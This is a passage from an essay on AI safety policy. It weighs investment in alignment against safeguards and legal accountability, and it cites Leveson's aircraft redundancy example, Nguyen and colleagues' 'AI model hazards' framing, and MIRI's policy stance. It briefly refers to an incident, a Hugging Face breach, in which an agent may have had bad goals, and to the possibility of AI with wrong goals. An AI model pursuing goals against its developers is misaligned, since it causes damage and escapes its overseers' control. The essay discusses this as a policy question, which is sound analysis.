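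Such cheap repairs run out, however, and adding safeguards does not always make a system safer. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control software as a precaution. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the duplication, not from the control software. Once a developer has made the cheap repairs, drift is no general reason to move money away from alignment, and rising capability is a reason to keep it there.

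The claim that alignment is the wrong target is strongest in law, because a court can decide whether managers should have stopped a run without knowing whether the agent had bad goals. Nguyen and colleagues propose that investigators treat incidents like the Hugging Face breach as "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company is accountable. They fear that starting an inquiry with the model's behavior will help the company defend itself.

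Preventing the next accident is a different task, and the model's behavior matters for it because that behavior affects how much damage each lapse does. Nguyen and colleagues also say that a model's outputs result from human decisions. If so, choosing what to reward in training is one of those decisions, and investigators can hold a company responsible for it just as they can for an unread alert.

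Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI think AI with the wrong goals would be lethal, but they call for an aggressive policy response and do not rely on companies to solve alignment in time. So someone can believe that misalignment is the greatest danger and still think the most urgent work is to change what governments and companies do.
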